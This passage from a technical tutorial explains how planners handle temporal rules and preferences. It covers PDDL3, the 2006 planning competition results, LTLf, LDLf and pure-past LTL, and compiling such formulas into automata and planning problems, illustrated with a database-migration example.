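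Other operators need different updates to the violation atom. For `sometime`, the atom starts true if the condition is false at the start, and an action that makes the condition true clears it. For `sometime-after`, the atom can switch between true and false repeatedly as new triggers occur. The compiler identifies which actions can affect each preference and changes only those. If the initial state has already broken an `always` or `sometime-before` preference, the compiler drops the preference and adds its penalty to the cost of every plan.

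The added effects change only the new atoms, so each original action can be applied in exactly the same situations as before. When `end` happens, each violation atom is true if and only if the plan has broken its preference. Percassi and Gerevini then reuse Keyder and Geffner's argument to show that the original and compiled plans have the same total cost.

### The 2006 competition and later planners

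Gerevini's *5th International Planning Competition* reports that five of the twelve planners at the 2006 competition could handle the new PDDL3 features. SGPlan came first in sixteen preference domains: six with soft goals only, five with soft rules about the trace, and five that mixed preferences with numbers and durations. No other planner came first in any. The IPC-5 awards page gives SGPlan first prize among planners without an optimality guarantee and lists HPlan-P, MIPS-XXL and YochanPS for distinguished performance in preference domains. Percassi and Gerevini credit HPlan-P with winning the track on soft trace rules, but in the official results it has five second places in that track.

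SGPlan divides a problem's constraints into groups, solves the much smaller subproblems, and then repairs the constraints that the combined solution breaks. Hsu, Wah and colleagues, in *Constraint Partitioning for Solving Planning Problems with Trajectory Constraints and Goal Preferences*, explain that the older method of dividing a problem by subgoal worked poorly with PDDL3 because soft goals and trace rules span multiple subgoals. They report that their improved version significantly outperformed the other competitors. It is less clear how well this success would carry over to new domains, because Coles and Coles (2011), in *LPRPG-P*, write that a later version, SGPlan 6, often handles preferences by recognising textual features of the domain file.

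The winning plans were also not necessarily good in absolute terms. Haslum, in *Quality of Solutions to IPC5 Benchmark Problems*, notes that no optimal planner had solved most of the problems, so nobody knew how much better the plans could have been. He looked for better solutions himself, partly with algorithms written for a single domain. One set of 20 problems concerned a factory that has to balance storage space against unfilled orders, and for 16 of them his specialised solver, rather than a competitor, found the best solution he knew of. Almost any plan was valid in that domain, and all the difficulty was in keeping the penalties low. Gerevini and Saetti (2009), in *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition*, also count finding high-quality plans under soft goals and constraints among the problems the competition left open.

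Much of the later improvement came from compilation, which lets planning with preferences benefit from progress in ordinary planners. Keyder and Geffner compiled problems with soft goals from the 2006 and 2008 competitions and ran them on LAMA, which has no built-in support for preferences. LAMA found the best plan, or the only one, in 97 of 110 problems, while the best planner with built-in support for soft goals did so in 34. But the results still depend heavily on the planner's search. Keyder and Geffner discuss an earlier experiment in which a planner with a poor estimate of costs gave up every soft goal.

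Coles and Coles built preferences into the search. Their planner, LPRPG-P, estimates which preferences it would have to break to reach each fact, and favors routes that break preferences with lower weights. Percassi and Gerevini compared it with compilation on the 100 problems with soft trace rules from 2006. A planner scores 1 on a problem if it matches the best known plan, and proportionally less if its plan has a higher penalty. A variant of LAMA scored 78.5 on the compiled problems, and LPRPG-P scored 69.8 on the originals. When only `sometime-before` preferences counted, which are the type the notice uses, the scores were 75.6 and 45.1 out of 80. In a purchasing domain with many soft goals, however, LPRPG-P scored 18.7 out of 20, and the next best planner scored 9.7.

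Optimal planning is still hard. Percassi and Gerevini also ran an optimal planner on a set of problems, most of them simplified to keep only 1 to 40 per cent of their original preferences. Its best setting solved 25 to 57 per cent of the problems, depending on the domain, except in the factory domain, where it solved none. Anyone who uses a large weight to imitate a hard rule should therefore expect to check the returned plan.

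### Ranking plans without prices

With a weight, a rule's author must state numerically how much the rule matters, which is awkward when the rule describes a fallback. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, propose a language called LPP in which the author can rank alternatives instead. In their example, Claire would like spaghetti, failing that pizza, and failing that crêpes. A plan in which she eats both pizza and crêpes ranks the same as one with pizza alone, because only the best alternative satisfied counts. A plan that satisfies none of them always ranks last.

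Each alternative also has a value that says how far it is from the ideal. These can be numbers, and Claire's are 0 for spaghetti, 0.4 for pizza and 0.5 for crêpes, so she hardly minds which of the last two she gets. They can also be words on a scale from best to worst. The administrator could write:

notified before migrated [best] ≫ notified at some point [good]

This ranks a late notice above no notice, which the single PDDL3 preference couldn't do. LPP also has conditional preferences, such as preferring a notice only if the database has users at the start, and it can refer to actions as well as states.

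An author can combine several preferences by adding up their values or by putting them in strict order with an operator called `lex`. Under `lex`, two plans are compared on the first preference listed, and on the next one only if they tie. If the backup preference comes first, a plan that satisfies it ranks above any plan that doesn't, even if the higher-ranked plan misses the deadlines of the eleven departments and any number of others.

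Weights can reproduce a strict ranking when the author knows all the preferences and the range of possible costs in advance. For example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 rank three preferences strictly because 4 is more than 2 + 1, provided that differences in action cost always stay below 1. With more preferences, the weights have to keep doubling, and an unbounded cost such as fuel can override the ranking.

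Gerevini and Long considered a qualitative approach for PDDL3 but chose a numeric one. A competition has to rank plans unambiguously, and without a single total, two plans that break different preferences may have no clear order. Numbers also suit existing software, because a compiled PDDL3 preference runs on any planner that handles action costs. Bienvenu and her co-authors tested LPP with their own proof-of-concept planner.

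Strict order also rules out limited trade-offs. An administrator might accept an hour's delay to warn users but not a week's. A weight can express that limit, but `lex` can't, because it puts any gain on a higher-ranked criterion ahead of any loss on lower-ranked ones. By contrast, the administrator wouldn't give up the backup for anything, but `lex` doesn't make it compulsory either. If no plan can make a backup, the top-ranked plan migrates without one.

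## Writing rules in LTLf and LDLf

PDDL3 gives an author ten ready-made operators but doesn't allow nesting them. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) starts from only two temporal operators, "next" and "until", but the author can nest them and combine them with "not", "and" and "or". Linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf) adds regular expressions, the pattern notation that programmers use to search text. Like a PDDL3 constraint, a formula in either logic is true or false of a trace s₀, s₁, …, sₙ.

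### The operators of LTLf

De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* defines when a formula is true at a position i of the trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The first three rows of the table are basic, as are "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). The other rows are abbreviations.

| Formula | Short for | True at position i if |
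| --- | --- | --- |
| p | – | the atom p is in sᵢ |
| X φ (next) | – | i < n and φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ (until) | – | ψ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1 |
| WX φ (weak next) | ¬X ¬φ | i = n, or φ is true at i + 1 |
| F φ (eventually) | true U φ | φ is true at some position from i to n |
| G φ (always) | ¬F ¬φ | φ is true at every position from i to n |
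| φ W ψ (weak until) | (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true from i to n |
| Last | ¬X true | i = n |

A bare atom concerns only s₀, so the administrator's goal becomes F(Last ∧ migrated ∧ old-deleted).

PDDL3 could not express the rule that a truck arriving at the depot must stay there until loaded. For a single truck, LTLf can:

G(at-depot → (at-depot U loaded))

The until operator (U) also requires someone to load the truck before the plan ends. With weak until (W) instead, the plan could end without anyone loading the truck.

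The atoms can also stand for actions, and De Giacomo and Vardi use them this way. Suppose every state after s₀ contains an atom for the action that produced it, such as did-migrate or did-verify. The plans "migrate, verify, migrate, delete-old" and "migrate, verify, verify, delete-old" then have different traces even if migrate doesn't reset verified, and this rule rejects only the dangerous one:

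G(did-migrate → (¬did-delete-old W did-verify))

After any migration, nobody may delete the old copy until someone has verified the new one.

De Giacomo and Vardi point out that a formula can require an action's precondition to be true whenever the action happens, but it can't express that the action is possible whenever its precondition is true. A trace contains only what happened, so a rule writer can't express "it must always remain possible to restore the old database" in LTLf unless they can reduce it to a fact about states, such as the existence of a usable backup.

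### What changes when a trace ends

Some familiar temporal formulas mean something else on a finite trace.

On an infinite trace, G F p ("always eventually p") means that p keeps recurring. On a finite trace, it means only that p is true in the last state. F p must be true at every position, including the last, where no later state can satisfy it. If p is true in the last state, F p is true at every position. F G p ("eventually always p") is equivalent on finite traces, because p is true from some point to the end exactly when it is true in the last state. Both formulas therefore reduce to F(Last ∧ p). If an administrator writes G F backed-up to require regular backups, the plan "migrate, delete-old, backup" satisfies the rule with a single backup at the end. Formulas with a connective between the two operators, such as G(p → F q), are still useful.

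The next operator causes more trouble. At the last state X φ is false for every φ, and WX φ is true for every φ. One consequence, which Campbell and Greenberg (2021), in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic*, note, is that "not next p" and "next not p" differ there: ¬X p is true and X ¬p is false. The administrator might write:

- G(did-migrate → X did-verify), so that a verification directly follows every migration
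- G(did-migrate → WX ¬did-delete-old), so that a deletion never directly follows a migration

Suppose a task's only goal is migrated and the plan is "backup, migrate". The plan violates the verification rule, as it should, because it ends with an unchecked copy. If the rule used WX instead of X, the plan would satisfy it. The plan satisfies the deletion rule because it deletes nothing, but with X in place of WX it would violate that rule merely because the last state has no next state. X is usually the right choice for requiring something in the next state, and WX for forbidding it.

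In practice, people have used next where they needed weak next. Declare is a language for business processes whose patterns are temporal formulas about tasks. One pattern forbids task b directly after task a, and Patrizi's lecture slides, *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give it as G(a → X ¬b). De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, observe that on finite traces the pattern also forbids a as the last task, which none of the informal descriptions of Declare had mentioned. They replace next with weak next.

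The end of the trace can also make two reasonable rules incompatible. Suppose every migration must be followed by a backup at some later point, and every backup by a migration:

G(did-migrate → F did-backup) ∧ G(did-backup → F did-migrate)

An infinite trace can satisfy both rules by alternating between migration and backup forever. In a finite plan with one action per step, the last of these actions is not followed by the other, so only plans with no migration and no backup satisfy both rules.

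Bauer and Haslum prove that repeating the last state forever gives the same result as the finite reading for every formula without next or weak next. With next, the results can differ even on a trace of one state. If that state contains p, X p ("next p") is false in LTLf but true if the state repeats. Anyone who writes a rule with next therefore needs to know which reading the planner applies.

### From PDDL3 to LTLf

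Each of the six untimed PDDL3 operators has an LTLf equivalent. Bauer and Haslum give formulas for all of them except `at end`. Only the `at end` formula uses the next operator, which is part of the definition of Last, so the other five carry over to LTLf unchanged by Bauer and Haslum's result about repeated states.

| PDDL3 | LTLf |
| --- | --- |
| `(at end p)` | F(Last ∧ p) |
| `(always p)` | G p |
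| `(sometime p)` | F p |
| `(at-most-once p)` | G(p → (p W G ¬p)) |
| `(sometime-after p q)` | G(p → F q) |
| `(sometime-before p q)` | ¬p W (q ∧ ¬p) |

A trace satisfies `(sometime-before p q)` if, for every position i where p is true, q is true at some position j < i.

Suppose first that a trace satisfies this definition. If p is never true, then G ¬p is true, so the weak until holds. Otherwise, let m be the first position where p is true. The definition requires q to be true at some position j < m. Since p is false everywhere before m, q ∧ ¬p is true at j and ¬p is true at every position before j, so ¬p U (q ∧ ¬p) holds.

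Now suppose the formula is true. If p is never true, the definition holds trivially. Otherwise, there is a position j where q is true and p is false, and p is also false at every position before j. Every occurrence of p therefore comes after j. Since the q at j precedes them all, the formula needs to constrain only the positions up to the first occurrence of p.

The "∧ ¬p" makes the order strict. Without it, the backup rule becomes

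¬migrated W backed-up,

which also accepts a backup that becomes true in the same state as the migration. This weaker rule avoids the trouble that `sometime-before` has with one-step commands and with replanning after a migration, and it still rejects "migrate, backup, delete-old". Unlike `(always (imply (migrated) (backed-up)))`, it doesn't require the backup to stay in existence after the migration, which may or may not be what the administrator wants.

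Such formulas are worth deriving instead of copying, because the published lists contain mistakes. Gerevini and Long write at-most-once with U where the table has W, so their formula rejects a plan in which p is still true in the last state, although their own definition accepts such a plan. De Giacomo and colleagues print G(p → p W ¬p), which every trace satisfies, so a planner given that formula would enforce nothing.

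### LDLf: rules as patterns

An LDLf formula can contain a path expression, a pattern that leads from one position in the trace to another.

| Path expression | Leads from i to j if |
| --- | --- |
| a condition π on one state | π is true in sᵢ, and j = i + 1 |
| φ? (test) | φ is true at i, and j = i |
| ρ₁; ρ₂ | ρ₁ leads from i to some k, and ρ₂ leads from k to j |
| ρ₁ + ρ₂ | ρ₁ or ρ₂ leads from i to j |
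| ρ* | zero or more repetitions of ρ lead from i to j |

Two operators turn path expressions into formulas. The diamond, ⟨ρ⟩φ, is true at position i if ρ leads from i to at least one position where φ is true. The box, [ρ]φ, is true at i if φ is true at every position to which ρ leads from i, so it is also true if ρ leads nowhere. In LDLf, tt is the formula that is always true and ff is the formula that is always false.

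A box followed by ff forbids a pattern. The rule against deleting after an unverified migration becomes:

[true*; did-migrate; (¬did-verify)*; did-delete-old]ff

The expression matches any number of initial steps, then a migration, then any number of steps without a verification, then a deletion. A trace that contains such a sequence breaks the rule, because ff (false) would have to hold after it.

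A test checks a formula, which can itself be temporal, without moving to the next state. Tests allow φ U ψ to be translated for any φ, by repeating "check φ, then move one state" until ψ is true. De Giacomo and Vardi's original translation has no test and works only if φ is a condition on a single state. Patrizi's version includes the test. Tests also give LDLf the constructs of a programming language. Patrizi defines "if φ then ρ₁ else ρ₂" as (φ?; ρ₁) + (¬φ?; ρ₂), and "while φ do ρ" as (φ?; ρ)*; ¬φ?. Rule writers can therefore use a written procedure with branches and loops as a rule.

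Papers define the end of the trace in two ways. In De Giacomo and Vardi's definitions, no step can leave the last state, so [true]ff is true at sₙ and is equivalent to Last. In later papers and Patrizi's slides, the final step moves past sₙ to position n + 1, where there is nothing left to read. The formula [true]ff, abbreviated end, is then true only at that position. A bare atom becomes ⟨p⟩tt, meaning that p is true in the state about to be read, and X φ becomes ⟨true⟩(φ ∧ ¬end), so that it is false at the last state. A rule copied from one convention to the other can be off by one. For example, ⟨(true; true)*⟩end is true of traces with an even number of states in the later convention, but of traces with an odd number in the original, because no step there reads the last state. The formulas here follow the later convention.

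### A rule that LTLf cannot express

Suppose two administrators, Ann and Bob, take turns supervising the work. Ann must be present in s₀, s₂ and so on, Bob must be present in s₁, s₃ and so on, and the trace must end with Bob's turn. Either of them may stay during the other's turn. In LDLf this is short:

⟨(ann; bob)*⟩end

De Giacomo and Vardi list this kind of alternation among the properties that LTLf cannot express. If both people are present in every state of a trace and nothing else changes, the trace satisfies the rule exactly when it has an even number of states. An LTLf version of the rule would therefore have to distinguish even lengths from odd ones, which LTLf cannot do.

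It can't. Let r be the number of states that follow the current position. All the states are identical and LTLf looks only forwards, so whether a formula is true depends only on r. Every formula eventually settles, meaning that beyond some value of r its truth value stops changing:

- An atom never changes.
- ¬φ settles when φ does, and φ ∧ ψ settles once both parts have.
- X φ has the value that φ had for r − 1, so it settles one step after φ.
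- φ U ψ is true for r if ψ is true for r, or if φ is true for r and φ U ψ is true for r − 1. Once φ and ψ have settled, there are three cases. If ψ is true, the until is true. If both are false, it is false. If only φ is true, the until keeps whatever value it had for r − 1.

The alternation rule never settles, because each additional state makes it switch between true and false. No LTLf formula is therefore equivalent to it.

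This example depends on Ann and Bob being able to be present at the same time. If they could not, LTLf could express the alternation as ann ∧ G(ann → X bob) ∧ G(bob → WX ann), because each state would show whose turn it was.

Few safety rules depend on whether a number is even, but some procedures do count in cycles. Take "make a backup directly after every third migration". Let M stand for (¬did-migrate)*; did-migrate, which leads to the position just after the next migration. The rule is:

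[M; M; M; (M; M; M)*]⟨did-backup⟩tt

LTLf can't express this either, because that requires counting the migrations in threes throughout the plan. It can express "never three migrations without a backup in between", where the count restarts at each backup and never has to go past three.

### How far each logic reaches, and what it costs

Two equivalences that De Giacomo and Vardi set out, partly from much older results, locate the boundary exactly. LTLf can express the same rules as first-order logic over finite ordered sequences, in which one can quantify over positions and compare them. For example, G(p → F q) becomes

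∀x (p(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ q(y))).

LDLf is as expressive as monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of positions. This makes it possible to express the rule about Ann and Bob. The formula says that there is a set of positions that includes the first position, excludes the last, and contains exactly one of each pair of neighbouring positions, and that Ann is present at every position in the set and Bob at every position outside it.

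Monadic second-order logic over finite sequences is in turn equivalent to regular expressions and to finite automata. LDLf can therefore express exactly the rules that a finite automaton can check. Neither LTLf nor LDLf can express the rule that a plan must contain as many backups as migrations, with no upper limit on either.

The extra power of LDLf doesn't make one basic question harder in the worst case. A formula is satisfiable if some trace makes it true. De Giacomo and Vardi show that deciding satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both logics, the same complexity as classical planning. For LDLf they translate the formula into an alternating automaton, a kind of automaton that can follow several branches at once, whose number of states grows only linearly with the formula. Deciding whether such an automaton accepts anything takes polynomial memory. That the problem is no easier than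 this follows from writing a whole planning problem as a formula. For each action a, the formula includes

G(X did-a → precondition of a),

and similar parts describe the effects, the facts that stay unchanged, the initial state and the goal. A trace satisfies the whole formula exactly when it comes from a plan.

De Giacomo and Vardi define LDLf instead of adding negation and conjunction directly to regular expressions. They reject that seemingly simpler option because the time needed to decide satisfiability would then grow faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials.

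### Pure-past LTL

Many safety rules concern what must already have happened. Pure-past LTL (PPLTL) has operators that refer to earlier positions in a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its last position. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) defines PPLTL with two basic operators and two abbreviations.

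| Formula | True at position i if |
| --- | --- |
| Y φ (yesterday) | i ≥ 1 and φ is true at i − 1 |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ is true at some k ≤ i, and φ is true at every position from k + 1 to i |
| O φ (once) | φ is true at some position from 0 to i |
| H φ (historically) | φ is true at every position from 0 to i |

The backup rule becomes

H(migrated → Y O backed-up).

In every state so far, if migrated is true, then backed-up was true in an earlier state. This follows the definition of `sometime-before` almost word for word, so it needs no derivation. Y is false at s₀, so a trace that begins with the database already migrated breaks the rule, as it does in PDDL3. Removing the Y gives the weaker rule that accepts a simultaneous backup.

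The planner can evaluate such a formula on the part of the trace it has already built, whereas for an LTLf formula it has to consider how the trace might continue. This difference lets De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti translate the rules into an ordinary planning problem with only polynomial growth. It also makes the corresponding deterministic automata exponentially smaller than those for LTLf in the worst case.

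Pure-past LTL can express exactly the same rules as LTLf. But the best translations known between them can make a formula triply exponentially longer, so converting an existing set of LTLf rules is usually impractical. The paper recommends using pure-past LTL where a rule is naturally about the past.

### Choosing a notation

Here are three of the administrator's rules in each notation. "Notice" requires users to hear about a migration when it happens or later. "Fresh check" means that nobody may delete the old copy unless someone has verified the new one since the last migration.

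| Notation | Backup first | Notice | Fresh check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDDL3 | `(sometime-before (migrated) (backed-up))` | `(sometime-after (migrated) (notified))` | `(always (imply (old-deleted) (verified)))`, if migrate resets verified |
| LTLf | ¬migrated W (backed-up ∧ ¬migrated) | G(migrated → F notified) | G(did-migrate → (¬did-delete-old W did-verify)) |
| LDLf | ⟨(¬migrated)*⟩end ∨ ⟨(¬migrated)*; (backed-up ∧ ¬migrated)⟩tt | [true*](⟨migrated⟩tt → ⟨true*; notified⟩tt) | [true*; did-migrate; (¬did-verify)*; did-delete-old]ff |
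| Pure-past LTL | H(migrated → Y O backed-up) | ¬(¬notified S (migrated ∧ ¬notified)) | H(did-delete-old → (¬did-migrate S did-verify)) |

Pure-past LTL is the most natural of the three logics for the backup and fresh-check rules, but it is awkward for the notice rule, which is clearer in LTLf. LDLf is clumsy for simple rules and better suited to forbidden patterns and procedures.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, surveyed two classes of students who were learning LTLf, and 24 people who had attended a symposium on finite-trace logics or worked with someone who had. When respondents translated English sentences into formulas for both infinite and finite traces, the two classes got 21 and 25 per cent of the formulas wrong, and the symposium group 34 per cent. The groups are hard to compare, because the symposium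 group answered only a random selection of the questions and had no lesson beforehand. All three did much better at deciding whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, with error rates of 2, 3 and 8 per cent. People writing rules can therefore check each new one against a few short traces, including some it should allow and some it should forbid.

One common error was leaving out "always" (G). The formula did-migrate → F did-backup needs a G in front to cover every migration. Without it, the formula applies only to s₀, where no action has happened yet, so did-migrate is false and every plan satisfies the formula. PDDL3 prevents this mistake because its operators have the "always" built in. But Greenman and colleagues didn't test PDDL3, LDLf or pure-past LTL, so how much that helps is unknown.

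The logics as defined here lack PDDL3's quantifiers and numeric conditions, so an author needs a separate copy of a rule for each database. LTLf can express deadlines counted in steps, but the formulas are long. For example, `(within 5 (notified))` becomes a disjunction of six formulas with zero to five nexts. Neither logic can express deadlines in minutes when actions take different amounts of time.

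PDDL3 has better tool support for simple rules, because some planners read its constraints directly, while a rule in one of the logics must first be translated. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti built a translator for pure-past LTL. Its output runs on Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, and on MyND, a planner for actions with uncertain outcomes. An administrator with only the backup and notice rules has little reason to leave PDDL3. The fresh check is a better reason to leave, particularly if somebody else maintains the domain file and might forget to make the migrate action reset verified.

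## Compiling temporal formulas into a planning problem

Most planners accept only a condition on the plan's last state as a goal, so a rule in LTLf, LDLf or pure-past LTL must first be translated. *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* (Torres and Baier, 2015) describes the general method. A program turns the formula into a finite automaton, then adds atoms to the planning problem that record the automaton's state after each action, so that the rule becomes a condition on the plan's last state.

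### From a formula to an automaton

The translation splits a formula into a part about the current state and a part about the rest of the trace. For weak until, the split is

φ W ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ WX(φ W ψ)).

The formula φ W ψ is true if ψ is true now, whatever happens later, or if φ is true now and φ W ψ is true from the next state on, if there is a next state. The backup rule is ¬migrated W (backed-up ∧ ¬migrated).

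| The current state contains | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Automaton state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| backed-up but not migrated | nothing | clear |
| neither | the whole rule again | waiting |
| migrated | no trace can satisfy it | broken |

These are the three states of the automaton introduced earlier. Each state represents what the rule still requires, and it is accepting if the plan may stop there. The state *waiting* is accepting because weak next allows a trace to end before any migration. The state *pending* is not accepting because its formula, "notified at some point", splits with the ordinary next.

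TLPLAN makes the same calculation during the search, one state at a time, and drops a partial plan when nothing could satisfy the remaining formula. Compilation does this calculation before the search, so the planner needs no temporal logic.

### From the automaton to the planning problem

The compiled problem has three new atoms, named after the automaton's states. The automaton reads the initial state ∅ and stays in waiting, so waiting is true at the start and the other two are false. Only two actions can move the automaton out of waiting:

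```
(:action backup
  :effect (and (backed-up)
               (when (waiting)
                     (and (clear) (not (waiting))))))

(:action migrate
  :effect (and (migrated) (not (verified))
               (when (waiting)
                     (and (broken) (not (waiting))))))
```

The keyword `when` introduces a conditional effect, which happens only if its condition is true just before the action. The actions `verify` and `delete-old` need no change, because both require a migration and the automaton has left the `waiting` state by then. The new goal is `(and (migrated) (old-deleted) (not (broken)))`.

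Here are the two plans that no condition on the original last state could tell apart.

| Step | "backup, migrate, delete-old" | "migrate, backup, delete-old" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ∅, waiting | ∅, waiting |
| 1 | {backed-up}, clear | {migrated}, broken |
| 2 | {backed-up, migrated}, clear | {backed-up, migrated}, broken |
| 3 | {backed-up, migrated, old-deleted}, clear | {backed-up, migrated, old-deleted}, broken |

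Only the plan on the left satisfies the new goal.

Twenty reachable planning states and three automaton states give 60 possible pairs. Only 28 are reachable, because most planning states determine the automaton state. In 16 of those 28, the rule can no longer be satisfied. Discarding them leaves the planner with 12 pairs, fewer than the 20 states it had without the rule.

### Nondeterministic automata and rules with quantifiers

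In the example, it was easy to see which actions advance the automaton. *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) gives a compilation that doesn't require identifying these actions and also works for nondeterministic automata. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, and it accepts a trace if at least one run on that trace ends in an accepting state.

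The split above leads to one quite naturally. If the current state contains a backup and no migration, both halves of the formula are true, so the automaton may move to clear or stay in waiting. A deterministic automaton has to resolve this overlap. Baier and McIlraith instead let several automaton atoms be true at once, and define each of them from the previous step and the current facts:

- waiting is true if it was true one step ago and migrated is false now
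- clear is true if it was true one step ago, or if waiting was true one step ago, backed-up is true now and migrated is false now

These definitions are derived predicates, which are facts that the planner computes from the current state instead of changing them through actions. Every action gets the same extra effects, which copy the current values into atoms that store the values from one step ago.

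After backup, waiting and clear are both true. After migrate, only clear is still true, which is enough to satisfy the rule. If the plan starts with migrate, both become false and stay false. The planner can therefore discard any state in which no automaton atom is true, so it doesn't need an atom for broken.

The encoding also handles quantifiers. For a rule about every database, Baier and McIlraith build one automaton and give its atoms a parameter, as in `(waiting ?d)`, so the same automaton works for any number of databases. The goal then requires the automaton to accept for every database. Their translation requires quantifiers that enclose temporal operators to be at the front of the formula. Some formulas can't be rewritten that way, such as "at every moment there is some x for which P is true now and Q will be true later".

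The translation can reveal when a rule requires an endless cycle. For example, no finite trace satisfies a formula that requires a now, b directly after every a, and a directly after every b. Baier and McIlraith's automaton for this formula has no accepting state, so whoever wrote the rule can see that it is at fault before running a planner. The method does not catch every contradiction, because checking whether a condition on a single state is consistent is undecidable when quantifiers are allowed.

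In the same year, Stefan Edelkamp published a translation of PDDL3 that builds a Büchi automaton for each constraint. A Büchi automaton reads infinite sequences and accepts those on which it visits accepting states infinitely often. A finite plan can meet that condition only if its last state counts as repeating forever. Baier and McIlraith object that this condition gives heuristic search no fact to use as a goal. They also point out that the translation replaces quantifiers with separate copies of the quantified formula for individual objects.

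Preferences can use the same automata. In a paper at the ICAPS 2006 *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning*, Baier, Hussell, Bacchus and McIlraith add one atom per rule that is true while the rule's automaton accepts. This atom joins the goal if the rule is a hard constraint and the plan metric if it is a preference. The automaton also helps to bound how good an unfinished plan can become. Their planner treats a preference as still achievable as long as some path leads from the current automaton state to an accepting one. It drops partial plans whose best possible total is worse than that of a plan it has already found.

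### Where the exponentials come from

The backup rule needs only two or three automaton states, but other formulas need far more. Suppose ten departments must each receive a notice at some point, in any order. An automaton for the whole rule must have a different state for each set of departments that may have received theirs, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In general, each state of a nondeterministic automaton (NFA) represents a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. A formula with m subformulas has up to 2ᵐ such sets, so the NFA can be exponentially larger than the formula.

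Baier and McIlraith build a separate automaton for each of the ten departments and require all ten to accept, which takes 20 automaton states instead of 1,024. This method works for any combination of temporal formulas using and, or and not, unless the combination is inside a temporal operator.

The DFA can be exponentially larger again, because it can't guess. Suppose a server has five configuration switches, p₁ to p₅, and a plan must end in a configuration that the server has already been in:

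F(¬Last ∧ (p₁ ↔ F(Last ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (p₅ ↔ F(Last ∧ p₅)))

Suppose a rule requires the final setting of five switches to have occurred earlier in the plan. The switches have 32 possible settings. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the final setting at the start, wait for it to occur, and check the guess at the end, which takes a few states per guess. A deterministic automaton has to track every setting that has occurred, since any of them might recur as the final one. It needs a separate state for each of the 2³² (over four billion) sets of settings, because for any two sets, some final setting would be legal after one and illegal after the other. A sixth switch adds only one clause to the formula, but it doubles the number of guesses to 64 and raises the number of sets to 2⁶⁴.

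When actions are deterministic, the NFA is enough, because the planner knows how the whole plan will unfold and can choose the NFA's transitions to match. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner needs a DFA, because an outcome can show that a chosen transition was wrong after the agent has already acted on it.

Some tools build the DFA anyway. Fuggitti (2020), in *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals*, uses LTLf2DFA to construct the complete automaton and then writes it into the PDDL domain. This is fine for a rule like the administrator's. The worst case also seems uncommon among rules that people want. In Baier and McIlraith's experiments, which used what they call reasonably natural goals, no automaton had more states than the size of its formula.

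### Letting the planner make the guesses

Alternating automata avoid both exponentials because their states are single subformulas. After reading a state of the trace, the automaton must satisfy a combination of subformulas joined by "and" and "or". An "and" opens several branches, and an "or" leaves a choice.

Torres and Baier compile this automaton directly and prove that the compilation is sound and complete. Baier and McIlraith's compiled states represent every possible run, whereas Torres and Baier's planner follows one run and makes the choices itself, using extra actions that have no counterpart in the real world. After each real action, the planner must use these extra actions to update the automaton before it can take another real action.

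After backup, the planner can either declare the backup rule satisfied or keep it open. If it keeps the rule open and then migrates, the bookkeeping cannot legally continue and the planner must backtrack, even though "backup, migrate" was a good start. The compiled problem is small, but each plan in it contains many more decisions.

Torres and Baier report that their encoding showed strengths and weaknesses in their own tests. It seemed significantly faster than the best existing method on some classes of formulas.

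### Storing the truth of formulas about the past

Pure-past LTL needs neither an automaton nor guesses. Its "since" operator splits like until, but backwards:

φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)).

Whether the formula is true now depends on the current facts and on whether it was true one step ago. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore store one atom for each subformula whose main operator is "yesterday" or "since". "Once" and "historically" count as forms of "since".

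The backup rule H(migrated → Y O backed-up) needs two of these atoms, which I will call nothing more exotic than what they mean:

- backup-earlier, true if some earlier state contained a backup
- violation-earlier, true if the condition inside H failed in some earlier state

Both are false at the start, and every action gets the same two conditional effects:

- backup-earlier becomes true if backed-up or backup-earlier is true
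- violation-earlier becomes true if violation-earlier is true, or if migrated is true and backup-earlier is false

The conditions refer to the state before the action, so the effects are the same for every action. The rule holds at the end if violation-earlier is false and the last state isn't itself a violation. Here is the plan that migrates too soon.

| After | Original facts | backup-earlier | violation-earlier | Rule true so far? |
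| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | ∅ | no | no | yes |
| migrate | {migrated} | no | no | no |
| backup | {backed-up, migrated} | no | yes | no |
| delete-old | {backed-up, migrated, old-deleted} | yes | yes | no |

In "backup, migrate, delete-old", backup-earlier is already true in the first state that contains migrated, so no violation occurs.

The correctness proof is by induction along the trace. Every stored atom is false at s₀, which is correct because "yesterday" is false in that state. If the stored atoms are correct in one state, they and the current facts determine the value of every subformula, and the next action copies the values needed into the next state. Since the compilation adds no actions and changes no preconditions, the original and compiled problems have the same plans.

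The k stored atoms can take at most 2ᵏ combinations of values, so the DFA for a pure-past formula is only singly exponential in size. The planner never has to write that automaton out.

| Formula | Alternating automaton | NFA | DFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTLf or LDLf | linear | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Pure-past LTL | linear | exponential | exponential |

This saving depends on the length of the formula, as the rule about the five switches shows. In pure-past LTL, the rule can be written as "the current setting is v, and it was v at some earlier time" for each of the 32 settings, joined with "or". The compilation then needs 32 stored atoms, which is manageable, but the formula doubles in length with every additional switch.

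### Rules written in LDLf

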